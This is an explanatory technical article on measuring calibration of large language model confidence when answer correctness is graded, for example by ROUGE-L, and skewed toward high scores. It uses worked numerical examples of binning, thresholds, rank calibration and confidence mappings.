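# Skewed correctness scores and binned calibration error

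## Confidence, graded correctness and expected calibration error

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the most widely used measure of how well a model's confidence matches the correctness of its answers. To calculate it, researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, compare average confidence with average correctness in each bin, and average the gaps. They first used ECE on classifiers, programs that pick a label such as "cat" or "dog", where every prediction is either correct or incorrect. Large language models (LLMs) write free text, which evaluators often grade on a sliding scale, for example by how many words it shares with a reference answer. Researchers can still calculate ECE from such grades, but it is less clear whether the result means much, particularly when most of the grades are close to the maximum.

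Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, reviewed the public reports on nine recent model releases and found no calibration figures. They want every subfield of natural language processing to report calibration alongside its usual metric, which in summarization is ROUGE, a graded measure of word overlap. They concede that for open-ended text, nobody has yet settled what should count as confidence or correctness.

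### Where the confidence number comes from

Confidence, written C below, is a number between 0 and 1 that a model or a separate estimator attaches to an answer. One way to get it is from the model's own probabilities. An LLM produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns each token a probability. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer. The product shrinks as the answer grows, so researchers often take its T-th root, where T is the number of tokens. For example, three tokens with probabilities 0.90, 0.80 and 0.95 have a product of 0.68, and the cube root of that is 0.88.

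Another way to get a model's confidence is to ask the model for it. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024), a study of confidence in single factual claims, had models rate their confidence in each claim from 0 to 10. It also derived confidence by drawing 20 further answers to the same prompt and checking which of them supported the claim.

Different methods of extracting confidence from a model can give different values for the same answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that a model's token probabilities may be well calibrated while its verbal statements of confidence are badly calibrated, or the reverse. An ECE figure therefore describes a model together with the extraction method, and is hard to interpret if the method isn't reported.

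### Correctness scores and ROUGE-L

The other quantity is the correctness score, S, which is binary if it takes only the values 0 and 1, and graded otherwise. Binary scoring suits a multiple-choice question or a sum, but it suits a paragraph less well, since a paragraph can be partly right. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) start from this problem in *Calibrating Long-form Generations from Large Language Models*. They have GPT-4 rate most of their long answers on a stepped scale, then rescale the ratings to run from 0 to 1. They also point out that a single confidence number becomes ambiguous when scores are graded. A confidence of 0.8 might mean an 80% chance that the answer is entirely right, or certainty that the answer is 80% right.

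ROUGE, which Chin-Yew Lin devised in 2004 to judge summaries, is an older source of graded scores and takes less compute. The relevant variant, ROUGE-L, has four steps.

1. Find the longest common subsequence, meaning the longest list of words that occurs in both the answer and the reference in the same order. Other words may stand in between. Call its length L.
2. Divide L by the number of words in the answer. This is precision.
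3. Divide L by the number of words in the reference. This is recall.
4. Combine the two in an F-score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If the answer has *a* words and the reference has *r* words, the last step simplifies to 2*L* / (*a* + *r*), so it is easy to work out by hand how the score behaves. Suppose the reference is "the treaty was signed in 1648".

| Answer | True? | L | Precision | Recall | ROUGE-L |
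|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| signed in 1648 | yes | 3 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| in 1648 the treaty was signed | yes | 4 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| the treaty was signed in 1658 | no | 5 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

The third answer is wrong but gets the highest score. It has only one wrong word, but that word is the one that matters to someone asking for the date. The first answer gets the highest score possible for its length. It has three words and the reference has six, so L cannot exceed 3 and the score cannot exceed 6/9. The second answer uses exactly the words of the reference but loses a third of the score because their order differs. The problem grows with the length of the reference. An answer that copies an n-word reference except for one word scores (n − 1)/n, so a wrong answer can score 0.95 against a twenty-word reference.

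Both kinds of error occur in real question answering. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a re-examination of methods for detecting false LLM answers, describes a model that was asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written and replied with a twelve-word sentence naming Jane Austen and the year 1813. The reference was only the year, so the formula above gives the answer a score of 0.15. In another case, the reference was "24 episodes" and the model answered "23 episodes", which is false but scores 0.50.

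How often this happens depends heavily on how the model phrases its answers. The study ran two small open models on three question sets and labelled every answer twice, once by whether its ROUGE-L score reached 0.3 and once by another LLM's verdict. For Mistral 7B on a set of real Google queries, prompted without examples, accuracy was 7.8% by ROUGE-L and 39.0% by the LLM judge. When the prompt included five sample answers showing the short format, the figures were 20.9% and 35.8%. For Llama 3.1 8B on trivia questions, again with sample answers, they were closer, at 63.7% and 69.4%.

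The study also had three people judge each of 200 answers, and ROUGE-L's agreement with them was very poor (a score of 0.14, against 0.72 for the LLM judge). But the researchers picked those 200 because ROUGE-L and the LLM judge disagreed on them, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary answers. The accuracy figures for the full question sets are better evidence, although they rely on an LLM's judgments rather than a person's.

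*Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (2025) defends ROUGE-L, reporting that it worked reliably as a label in the paper's own experiments because correct answers were plentiful and fairly short, so the score amounted to checking for key words. For long-form text, the paper recommends more robust methods. ROUGE-L works tolerably when the answer and reference have the same length and form, but badly when a long answer is compared with a one-word reference. *The Illusion of Progress* calls the penalty on long answers the most frequent error, and that error lowers scores. When a model has learned to phrase its answers like the references, scores crowd near 1 and the "1658" kind of error becomes the main concern.

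### From calibration to ECE

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss et al., 2017) gives the usual definition of calibration for binary correctness. A model is calibrated if, among all the predictions it makes with confidence c, a fraction c are correct. For example, we expect 80 of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8 to be correct. For graded scores, the average score naturally replaces the fraction correct. A model is mean-calibrated if the answers it gives with confidence c have an average correctness score of c, or E[S | C = c] = c for every c that occurs. If S takes only the values 0 and 1, its average is the fraction correct, so mean calibration reduces to the binary definition.

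The true calibration error is the average distance from this ideal over the whole population of answers:

E[ | E[S | C] − C | ]

Nobody can compute this directly from a finite test set when confidence varies continuously. A model might report 0.8713 exactly once, and one answer is no basis for an average. Binning gets around the difficulty by pooling answers whose confidences are close. With n answers in total and n_b of them in bin b, the formula is

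ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) × | mean confidence in b − mean score in b |

Each bin contributes its gap, weighted by its share of the answers. The number n_b is the bin occupancy, and empty bins contribute nothing. *Atomic Calibration* describes this graded version in an appendix. The bins are still based on confidence, but the average graded label replaces the fraction correct.

Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019) observe in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* that the 2015 paper they credit with proposing ECE did not specify where the bins go. Guo and colleagues divided the confidence scale into equal-width bins, and this choice is still in use. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026), on automated marking of student answers, uses ten such bins, and *BaseCal* (2026), on correcting the confidence of LLMs, also uses equal-width bins. Both papers work with binary correctness.

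*Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) illustrates the procedure with a classifier that labels nine pictures as cat, dog or toad. The classifier's confidence is the probability it assigns to the label it picks. Of the five bins used, two are empty.

| Bin | Confidences | Mean confidence | Fraction correct | Gap | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.51, 0.58 | 0.545 | 0.500 | 0.045 | 2/9 |
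| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.63, 0.64, 0.70, 0.78 | 0.688 | 0.750 | 0.063 | 4/9 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 0.83, 0.85, 0.92 | 0.867 | 0.667 | 0.200 | 3/9 |

With five bins, the weighted gaps add up to 0.104. With ten, the same nine predictions give 0.176. The result also depends on how the bins treat their edges. Guo and colleagues let each bin include its upper edge but not its lower one, so the prediction with confidence 0.70 belongs to the bin from 0.6 to 0.7. Moving it to the next bin up raises the ten-bin figure to 0.236. The classifier is the same in all three cases, so the differences come only from the binning. Nine predictions are far too few for a serious estimate, and the figure would vary less on a test set of normal size.

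A reliability diagram uses the same bins and plots each one's mean correctness against its mean confidence. Calibrated bins lie on the diagonal, overconfident ones below it and underconfident ones above it. Guo and colleagues used these diagrams to compare a small, old image classifier with a much deeper and more accurate one, and found that the deeper network's confidence was well above its accuracy. They also warn that the diagram does not show how many predictions each bin holds, so a point far from the diagonal may represent three answers or three thousand. For this reason, they print a histogram of the confidences above each diagram.

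### Three forecasters and 1,000 answers

Suppose an evaluator has graded 1,000 answers, of which 600 score 1.0, 250 score 0.8, and 150 score 0.2. The total is 600 + 200 + 30 = 830, so the mean score is 0.83. These invented numbers illustrate the skewed pattern at issue, with most scores at or near the top and a minority of poor answers.

Three forecasters attach confidence to the answers. Forecaster A always says 1.0, and Forecaster B always says 0.83. Forecaster C can tell the groups apart, though its confidence levels are imperfect. It says 0.90 for the best answers, 0.75 for the middling ones and 0.40 for the poor ones. Ten equal-width bins are enough for all three.

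All of A's answers fall in the top bin. Mean confidence there is 1.0 and the mean score is 0.83, so the ECE is 0.17. B's answers also share a single bin, where mean confidence and mean score are both 0.83, and the ECE is 0. C's answers occupy three bins:

| Group | Answers | C's confidence | Mean score | Gap | Gap × share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| best | 600 | 0.90 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.0600 |
| middling | 250 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.0125 |
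| poor | 150 | 0.40 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.0300 |

The last column sums to an ECE of 0.1025. C's confidence is slightly too low on the good answers and too high on the poor ones, and both errors add to the ECE.

B has the lowest ECE, at 0, followed by C at 0.1025 and A at 0.17. B's reliability diagram also looks perfect, with a single point on the diagonal. But B's confidence scores give no information about individual answers. Someone with time to recheck 150 of the 1,000 answers would find every poor one by taking the 150 with C's lowest confidence. A and B provide nothing to sort by, and a random 150 would contain about 22 poor answers.

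B's ECE is exactly zero partly because 0.83 is the mean score of these same answers. On a fresh sample of 1,000 answers from the same mix, the mean score would usually be within about 0.01 of 0.83. B's ECE would equal that difference, and the ranking would not change.

This weakness is well known from binary correctness. In Pavlovic's example, seven of ten pictures show cats, and a classifier that answers "cat" every time with confidence 0.7 has an ECE of 0. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, note that a constant forecast at the overall success rate is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling good predictions from bad. They connect this with the distinction DeGroot and Fienberg drew in 1983 between calibration and refinement, which is roughly how well a forecaster separates the cases. ECE measures only calibration. If C had said 1.0, 0.8 and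 0.2, it would have matched every score exactly, while B matched only the average, yet both would have had an ECE of 0. *Atomic Calibration* and *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* both report a squared error alongside ECE, as well as a measure of how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones.

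## What calibration means when an answer can be partly correct

When answers can be partly correct, a confidence of 0.8 could mean a predicted average score, the probability that the score exceeds some threshold, or only a position in a ranking. Each reading has its own definition of calibration, and a forecaster can be calibrated under one definition but not another.

| Notion | Question it answers |
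|---|---|
| Mean calibration | Do answers with confidence 0.8 score 0.8 on average? |
| Threshold calibration | Do 80% of the answers with confidence 0.8 score above a chosen mark? |
| Level-by-level calibration | If the forecaster sees a 30% chance of a score of exactly 0.6, do 30% of such answers score 0.6? |
| Rank calibration | Do answers with higher confidence score higher on average? |
| Answer-by-answer agreement | Does the confidence in this answer match the score that people gave this answer? |

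When correctness is binary, mean, threshold and level-by-level calibration are the same condition, so research on classifiers could use one name for all three. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021), a statistical paper on forecasts of real-valued quantities, describes the same split between binary outcomes, which have one universal standard of reliability, and real-valued outcomes, which have several weaker ones. Its approach is to choose a summary of the forecast, such as the mean, and require that summary to be calibrated.

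Mean calibration requires a forecast to match the average correctness score, regardless of how the scores spread around that average. Suppose every answer in one set of 100 scores 0.8, while in another set of 100, 80 answers score 1 and 20 score 0. A forecaster who always predicts 0.8 is mean-calibrated on both sets. But someone who can only use fully correct answers would find 80 in the second set and none in the first.

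### Turning a graded score into right or wrong

Most studies of LLM confidence avoid the problem by choosing a threshold t and counting an answer as correct if its score exceeds t. Calibration then means P(S > t | C = c) = c. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider existing calibration measures ready for use when correctness is binary or can be made binary with a standard threshold.

However, the choice of threshold can determine the result. Of the 1,000 invented answers in the earlier example, 600 score 1.0, 250 score 0.8 and 150 score 0.2. A threshold of 0.3 counts 850 of them as correct, while a threshold of 0.9 counts only 600. Forecaster B, whose confidence is always 0.83, has a mean calibration error of 0, but its error is 0.02 with the 0.3 threshold and 0.23 with the 0.9 threshold. The table also includes a threshold of 0.1 and a Forecaster D, whose confidence always equals the answer's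 score.

| Forecaster | Mean calibration error | Error at t = 0.1 | Error at t = 0.3 | Error at t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (always 1.0) | 0.17 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| B (always 0.83) | 0 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.23 |
| C (0.90, 0.75 or 0.40) | 0.1025 | 0.2125 | 0.1825 | 0.3075 |
| D (the exact score) | 0 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

At a threshold of 0.1, every answer counts as correct, so A, which always predicts 1, is perfectly calibrated. At 0.3, B has the lowest calibration error. D predicts every score exactly, but its error at 0.3 is four times B's because it assigns 0.8 to answers that now count as fully correct and 0.2 to answers that count as wrong.

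A short formula connects the two notions. For scores between 0 and 1, the mean score is the share of answers above the threshold, averaged over all thresholds:

E[S | C = c] = ∫₀¹ P(S > t | C = c) dt

In the example, the share above t is 1 for thresholds below 0.2, 0.85 from 0.2 to 0.8, and 0.60 from 0.8 up to 1. The average is 0.2 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.83. B's confidence matches this average but none of the three shares. If any score falls strictly between 0 and 1, the share changes with the threshold, so a forecaster who gives one number can't be calibrated for all thresholds at once.

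### The ROUGE thresholds in use

The usual ROUGE-L threshold is 0.3. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) used it to label answers from the OPT family of language models as correct or incorrect, then compared the labels with human judgments of 200 answers each from TriviaQA and CoQA. The labels matched the human judgments for 96% of the answers on TriviaQA, where most reference answers are single words or very short phrases. They matched for 89% on CoQA, where the questions are about a supplied passage and some reference answers are longer. *Semantic Density* (2024) also uses 0.3, while *Shifting Attention to Relevance* (2023) uses 0.5. *Probabilities Are All You Need* (2025) describes 0.3 to 0.5 as the common range.

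Kuhn and colleagues give no derivation for 0.3, but the ROUGE-L formula suggests why such a low threshold works for short references. If the reference is one word and the answer has *a* words including that one, the score is 2/(*a* + 1). This exceeds 0.3 for answers of up to five words, but exceeds 0.5 only for answers of one or two words. A threshold of 0.3 therefore accepts a short phrase that contains the right word. It is far too lenient for long references, because an answer that copies a twenty-word reference but gets 13 of the words wrong scores 0.35 and passes.

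*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) warns that the right threshold may vary by model and dataset. It replaces ROUGE-L with an LLM judge that rates each answer's consistency with the reference from 0 to 100. The judge's prompt is adapted from earlier work that counts ratings above 70 as accurate, so there is still a threshold, but on the judge's rating instead of ROUGE-L.

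The choice of threshold can also depend on which kind of mislabelling does more harm. *Adaptation with Self-Evaluation to Improve Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2023), which studies models that decline to answer when unsure, compared several thresholds with manual labels. Higher thresholds caught more of the wrong answers but also marked more correct ones as wrong. The paper favours catching more wrong answers because it is concerned with safety-critical uses, where accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a correct one.

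Kuhn and colleagues report that their results hardly depend on the threshold. They measure success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a better confidence score than a randomly chosen incorrect one.

| Criterion | TriviaQA accuracy | TriviaQA AUROC | CoQA accuracy | CoQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L above 0.3 | 50.6% | 0.828 | 82.4% | 0.767 |
| ROUGE-L above 0.5 | 45.6% | 0.835 | 76.6% | 0.738 |
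| exact match | 39.4% | 0.828 | 64.6% | 0.675 |

On TriviaQA the AUROC is stable, and on CoQA it falls noticeably only with exact matching. But AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so this stability doesn't carry over to calibration error. ECE is at least the absolute difference between mean confidence and accuracy, because that difference is the weighted average of the signed gaps in the bins, while ECE averages their absolute values. CoQA accuracy drops by 17.8 percentage points between the loosest and the strictest criterion. If the same confidences are scored under both criteria, the two ECE values must therefore add up to at least 0.178, whatever the confidences are, so at least one value is 0.089 or more.

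In other experiments, even the ranking of competing methods depended on the threshold. Xinmeng Huang, Shuo Li and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty in Language Models*, had GPT-3.5 answer TriviaQA questions and compared six measures of confidence or uncertainty by AUROC. The answer's plain negative log-likelihood looked worse than the other measures at ROUGE-L thresholds below 0.2 and was the best at thresholds above 0.8. *Semantic Density* varied the threshold from 0.1 to 1.0. As the threshold rose, the AUROC of the paper's own method generally increased, while that of most rivals decreased.

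When most scores lie near 1, a low threshold labels nearly all answers correct, so a forecaster who always predicts 1.0 looks well calibrated. A high threshold can label similarly good answers differently because of small differences in wording. For example, suppose an answer must score above 0.9 to count as correct. Against a twenty-word reference, an answer with one changed word passes, but an answer with two changed words scores exactly 0.9 and fails.

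The source code of LM-Polygraph, a toolkit for comparing uncertainty measures on LLMs, documents ECE as "Only applicable to binary quality metrics". However, the function sorts confidences into 20 equal-width bins and takes the mean of the labels in each, which works just as well for labels such as 0.8, and it doesn't reject them. A user who supplies raw ROUGE-L scores gets the graded ECE, an estimate of mean calibration error. Following the documentation requires choosing a threshold first, and the resulting ECE estimates how far confidence is from the probability that a score passes that threshold.

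### A probability for every level

A forecaster can avoid choosing a threshold by giving a probability for each possible score, such as 60% for 1.0, 25% for 0.8 and 15% for 0.2. Statisticians call such forecasts auto-calibrated if, among cases with the same forecast distribution, the outcomes follow that distribution. *Hierarchies of Calibration* (2026) describes this as the strongest notion of calibration that refers only to forecasts and outcomes. Marginal calibration is much weaker and requires only that the average of the forecast distributions over all cases match the overall distribution of outcomes.

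Like mean calibration, auto-calibration doesn't guarantee useful forecasts, because a forecaster can meet it by giving all 1,000 answers the same distribution of 60%, 25% and 15%.

Auto-calibration is hard to test, since few answers share exactly the same forecast distribution. Yukun Huang and colleagues, in their 2024 work on long answers, made an early attempt at a test for LLMs by checking one level at a time. Write q_s for the probability that the model gives to score s. Their error for that level is

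ECE(s) = E[ | P(S = s | q_s) − q_s | ]

and their overall measure, ECE-M, weights each level by how often it occurs:

ECE-M = Σ_s P(S = s) × ECE(s)

They tested five models: two sizes of Llama 2, Llama 3 8B, Vicuna 13B and GPT-3.5. Three of the four tasks were question answering, with 500 questions each. ASQA has ambiguous factual questions, ELI5 has questions that call for simple explanations, and QAMPARI has questions whose answers are lists. The fourth task was to summarize 100 news articles from the CNN/DailyMail collection. Scores ranged from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. GPT-4 assigned them except on QAMPARI, where the researchers compared the lists with the reference answers.

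Binary and graded self-evaluation are two of the methods used to get the probabilities. In binary self-evaluation, the model judges several times whether its own answer is true. The share of "true" verdicts becomes the probability of a score of 1, and the rest goes to a score of 0. In graded self-evaluation, the model rates its answer ten times on a scale from 0 to 5, and those ratings form the distribution.

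On the news summaries, binary self-evaluation had an ECE-M of 78.5% and graded self-evaluation 15.2%, averaged over the five models. The two methods were much closer on the study's other two measures. The correlation between expected confidence and score was 11.2% for the binary method and 19.2% for the graded one. The measure of how well confidence picks out summaries scoring at least 0.8 was 90.6% for the binary method and 92.0% for the graded one.

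Frequency weighting explains how this can happen. Take the 1,000 answers again and consider forecasters who are certain of the same score every time.

| Forecast for every answer | Error at 0 | Error at 0.2 | Error at 0.8 | Error at 1.0 | Plain sum | ECE-M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| certainly 0 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 2.00 | 0.445 |
| certainly 0.8 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 1.50 | 0.570 |
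| certainly 1.0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.325 |

The average score is 0.83, so "certainly 0" is the most mistaken of the three forecasts, and it has the largest plain sum of errors. But its largest error falls on a level that never occurs, so that error gets a weight of zero, and "certainly 0" has a better ECE-M than "certainly 0.8". The level with 60% of the answers accounts for most of the total in every row. The distance between levels doesn't affect ECE-M, so a forecast of 0 for an answer that scores 1.0 counts the same as a forecast of 0.8. Yukun Huang and colleagues acknowledge this last limitation and report the correlation because of it.

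One of the study's baselines in effect predicted "certainly 0" for long answers. It used the probability of the whole text as confidence, which put practically all the weight on a score of 0. On ASQA, this baseline had the second-best ECE-M of six methods, 28.2%, although its correlation with the scores was only 0.7%. Yukun Huang and colleagues call the ECE-M figure misleading and conclude that no single calibration measure is enough.

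The study's appendix puts most of the news summaries' scores around 0.8, with little variance, so the 78.5% on those summaries seems to come from that cluster rather than from perfect scores. The "certainly 0" baseline provides a check. If no summary scored 0, that baseline's ECE-M is the sum of the squared shares of the levels. It came to 77.2%, which requires one level to hold about 87% of the summaries. If that level is 0.8 and the remaining 13% scored 0.6, the mean would be 0.774, close to the two Llama 2 models' averages of 0.770 and 0.776.

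Binary self-evaluation assigns probability only to scores of 0 and 1, so it gives none to 0.8. With 87% of the summaries at 0.8, this alone adds 0.87 × 0.87, or about 76 percentage points, to its ECE-M. Yukun Huang and colleagues say that the method overestimated correctness, but overconfidence can account for very little of the 78.5%, because a baseline that predicted a score of 0 for every summary got nearly the same figure. The 15.2% for graded self-evaluation is also little evidence of skill. By the same reconstruction, a forecaster who predicted 0.8 with certainty every time, without reading the summaries, would have had an ECE-M of about 13%.

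The percentages are approximate because the reconstruction treats the average over five models as one distribution. Results on QAMPARI, where average scores were only 11% to 24%, also support the explanation. With averages that low, many of the lists probably scored 0, a level that binary self-evaluation covers. Binary self-evaluation had the lower ECE-M there, 25.2% compared with 42.8% for the graded method.

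### Keeping only the order

Rank calibration requires only that higher confidence go with a higher expected score, not that confidence match the score. Xinmeng Huang and colleagues introduced the idea in *Uncertainty in Language Models* to compare uncertainty measures with very different ranges, some confined to 0 to 1 and others able to exceed 100, without setting a threshold on ROUGE. LM-Polygraph's ECE code handles different ranges with an option to rescale confidence so that the lowest value in the test set becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Each rescaled value then depends on those two extremes.

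Let r(c) = E[S | C = c] be the expected score at confidence c. Confidence is rank-calibrated if, for every c that occurs,

P(C ≥ c) = P( r(C) ≥ r(c) )

Under rank calibration, if an answer's confidence is in the top 10%, the expected score at that confidence is also in the top 10% of expected scores. The rank-calibration error (RCE) is the average absolute difference between these two percentile ranks.

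A confidence with a low RCE can't necessarily be read as a forecast of the score. Forecaster C puts the three groups of answers in the right order, so its RCE is 0. If it halved all its confidences, the RCE would still be 0, but the best answers would have a confidence of 0.45 despite their perfect score. Xinmeng Huang and colleagues prove that, for binary correctness, a confidence measure can have any RCE above 0 and up to 0.5 together with any true calibration error in the same range.

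They also prove that a suitable order-reversing transformation is enough to turn rank-calibrated uncertainty into calibrated confidence. Their argument also applies to graded scores and mean calibration, with r as the transformation. Using it requires estimating r from scored answers, usually by pooling answers with similar confidence.

Calculating the RCE requires the same estimate, so rank calibration still needs bins. Xinmeng Huang and colleagues sort the answers into equal-mass bins, take the mean uncertainty and mean score in each, and compare each bin's rank by uncertainty with its rank by score. Equal-mass bins hold similar numbers of answers, but the result still depends on the number of bins, and they say that the estimate has had no thorough statistical analysis.

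Tied confidences cause a further difficulty. B gives every answer the same confidence, so both sides of the definition are 1 and its RCE is 0. Adding a tiny random amount to each confidence would break the ties in an order unrelated to the scores, and the RCE would jump to 0.5. The binned estimate is about 0.5 even without this change if the software splits B's 1,000 tied answers arbitrarily into 20 bins of 50. The bins then have equal mean confidence but slightly different mean scores, and the estimate counts these chance differences as ranking errors. In this case the binned estimate describes B's usefulness better than the exact RCE does, but only because of how the binning handles ties.

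Even without a threshold, the choice of correctness score affects the result. For Llama 2 on TriviaQA, the RCE of the negative log-likelihood was 0.022 with ROUGE-L and 0.049 with METEOR, another measure of word overlap. For real Google queries, the two figures were 0.211 and 0.209. Changing only the correctness score more than doubled the RCE on TriviaQA, though the difference between datasets was far larger.

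A simpler approach, which needs no bins, is to calculate the rank correlation between confidence and score. Flores, Ernst and Cheung (2025), in *Improving the Calibration of Confidence Scores in Text Generation*, measure calibration this way, using ROUGE-L to score summaries. One of their confidence scores is the probability of the model's best candidate text divided by that of a lower-ranked candidate. This ratio is never below 1 and a ROUGE score is never above 1, so the ratio can't be a forecast of the score, although it may order the answers well. On CNN/DailyMail, the best of nine confidence scores reached a rank correlation of 0.38. Flores and colleagues see a need for a measure closer to ECE for continuous scores, since a user can't learn from a correlation what score to expect when the confidence is 0.9.

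### Comparing each answer with a human score

With right-or-wrong labels, a confidence of 0.7 is 0.3 or 0.7 away from the label on every answer, even if the forecaster is calibrated. If annotators instead grade answers on a scale, confidence can be compared directly with their score, and a confidence of 0.7 exactly matches a score of 0.7. The average absolute difference between confidence and human score can then serve as a measure, without bins or a threshold.

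If the scores of the 1,000 answers came from people, this measure would be 0 for D, 0.1025 for C, 0.17 for A and 0.204 for B. B has a perfect ECE but ranks last on this measure because no answer has a score of 0.83. The measure cannot be lower than the mean calibration error, since differences in opposite directions can't cancel.

However, A's lead over B is a reason for caution about absolute differences. The constant forecast with the smallest average absolute difference is the median score, which is 1 when more than half of the scores are 1. In that case, a forecaster with no knowledge of individual answers does best by always claiming certainty. Squared differences remove this incentive because their average is smallest when the constant forecast is the mean score, here 0.83.

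Human scores are also expensive and imprecise. Yukun Huang and colleagues had three annotators score 75 answers each for ASQA and ELI5, and used the average scores to judge automatic evaluators rather than confidence. GPT-4's ratings differed from the human averages by 0.129 on ASQA and 0.091 on ELI5. The annotators agreed less on ELI5, the more open-ended task. Random errors of this kind largely cancel in a bin of many answers, but not in an answer-by-answer comparison, where a typical error of 0.09 to 0.13 is about as large as forecaster C's entire 0.1025. GPT-4 ratings would therefore be a poor substitute for human scores in this comparison, unless the forecasters differed by much more than that.

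## How a pile-up of high correctness scores reaches the bins

ECE bins answers by confidence, so skewed correctness scores alone don't change which answers are in each bin. If all 1,000 invented answers scored 0, the bins for forecasters A, B and C would still hold the same answers, and only the gaps between average confidence and average correctness would change.

Confidence can also pile up when correctness scores do not. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision*, had 14 models repair faulty code. Most tokens in a typical repair had high probabilities, and a few had far lower ones. Averaging over all tokens hid the few low ones, so good and bad repairs had similar confidence. Yet on one set of 777 bugs, the models reproduced the reference repair only 14% to 41% of the time. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026),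 in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, found a similar pattern in multiple-choice questions, where many models trained to follow instructions put nearly all their probability on one option, whatever the question.

Skewed scores still affect ECE indirectly, through confidence fitted to them, through the average score, and through the spread of scores inside each bin.

### Confidence fitted to the scores

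Many uncertainty measures don't run from 0 to 1, so software has to convert them before anyone can calculate an ECE. *LM-Polygraph* (2023) describes a conversion based on ROUGE-L for its toolkit's demonstration app. The app sorts validation answers into bins by uncertainty and averages their ROUGE-L scores in each bin. A new answer gets the average of the bin its uncertainty falls into. Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, call this "Performance-Calibrated Confidence". They also offer a version that uses isotonic regression to fit a curve that never rises as uncertainty rises.

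This kind of confidence is skewed in the same way as the scores. Suppose an uncertainty measure sorts the 1,000 answers into five groups of 200, and a forecaster E uses each group's mean score as its confidence for that group.

| Group | Answers scoring 1.0 | Scoring 0.8 | Scoring 0.2 | E's confidence | E's confidence with better answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| least uncertain | 170 | 25 | 5 | 0.955 | 0.991 |
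| second | 150 | 35 | 15 | 0.905 | 0.981 |
| third | 130 | 50 | 20 | 0.870 | 0.974 |
| fourth | 100 | 60 | 40 | 0.780 | 0.956 |
| most uncertain | 50 | 80 | 70 | 0.640 | 0.928 |

E's confidences fall in four of ten equal-width bins. The last column shows what happens when each answer's shortfall from a perfect score is divided by five, so that 0.8 becomes 0.96 and 0.2 becomes 0.84. The uncertainty values and the groups stay the same, but all 1,000 answers now fall in the top bin.

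This crowding isn't an error, because any mean-calibrated forecaster's average confidence equals the mean score m, which forces most answers into the top bin when m is high enough. If a share p of the answers has confidence of 0.9 or less, each of those falls at least 0.1 short of 1, so the average shortfall, 1 − m, is at least 0.1 × p. With a mean score of 0.98, p can be at most 20%, so at least 80% of the answers must be in the top bin. With a mean of 0.95, at least half must be there. With a mean of 0.83, this argument sets no limit on p.

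The fit becomes a problem when the validation answers are easier than the ones the forecaster is later applied to. If E were fitted to give the confidences in the last column and then applied to the original answers, its mean confidence would be 0.966 against a mean score of 0.83, for an ECE of 0.136. *LM-Polygraph* warns that the quality of its fitted confidence depends heavily on the size and diversity of the validation set.

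### Mapping raw uncertainty to the range 0 to 1

Other conversions use only the uncertainty values, and they can put the same answers in quite different bins. In *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) compared two such conversions with a mapping fitted to correctness. They gave more than 50 models tasks with one correct long answer, such as multiplying matrices, and marked each unit of the answer, such as a matrix entry, as right or wrong. They estimated every mapping on one part of the data and applied it to the rest.

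- Z-score with sigmoid subtracts the mean from each raw value, divides by the standard deviation to get z, and takes 1/(1 + e^(−z)).
- Min-max scaling maps the 1st percentile of the raw values to 0 and the 99th to 1, with a straight line in between. It sets anything outside that range to 0 or 1.
- Binned mapping divides the range of raw values into 5, 10 or 100 equal-width bins and replaces each value with the share of correct units in its bin.

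To see how the mappings change bin occupancy, suppose the raw value for E's five groups is the average log-probability per token, where numbers closer to 0 mean more confidence. The binned mapping here uses five bins and averages graded scores.

| Group | Raw value | Mean score | Z-score with sigmoid | Min-max | Binned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| least uncertain | −0.05 | 0.955 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
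| second | −0.10 | 0.905 | 0.65 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| third | −0.15 | 0.870 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| fourth | −0.25 | 0.780 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| most uncertain | −0.95 | 0.640 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| answers in the top bin | | | 0 | 400 | 600 |
| ECE, ten bins | | | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0 |

Z-scoring followed by a sigmoid gives an average raw value a confidence of 0.5, however good the answers are. An answer reaches the top bin only if its raw value is at least about 2.2 standard deviations above the mean, as about 1.4% of values are in a normal distribution. In the example, the top bin would be empty even if every answer were perfect.

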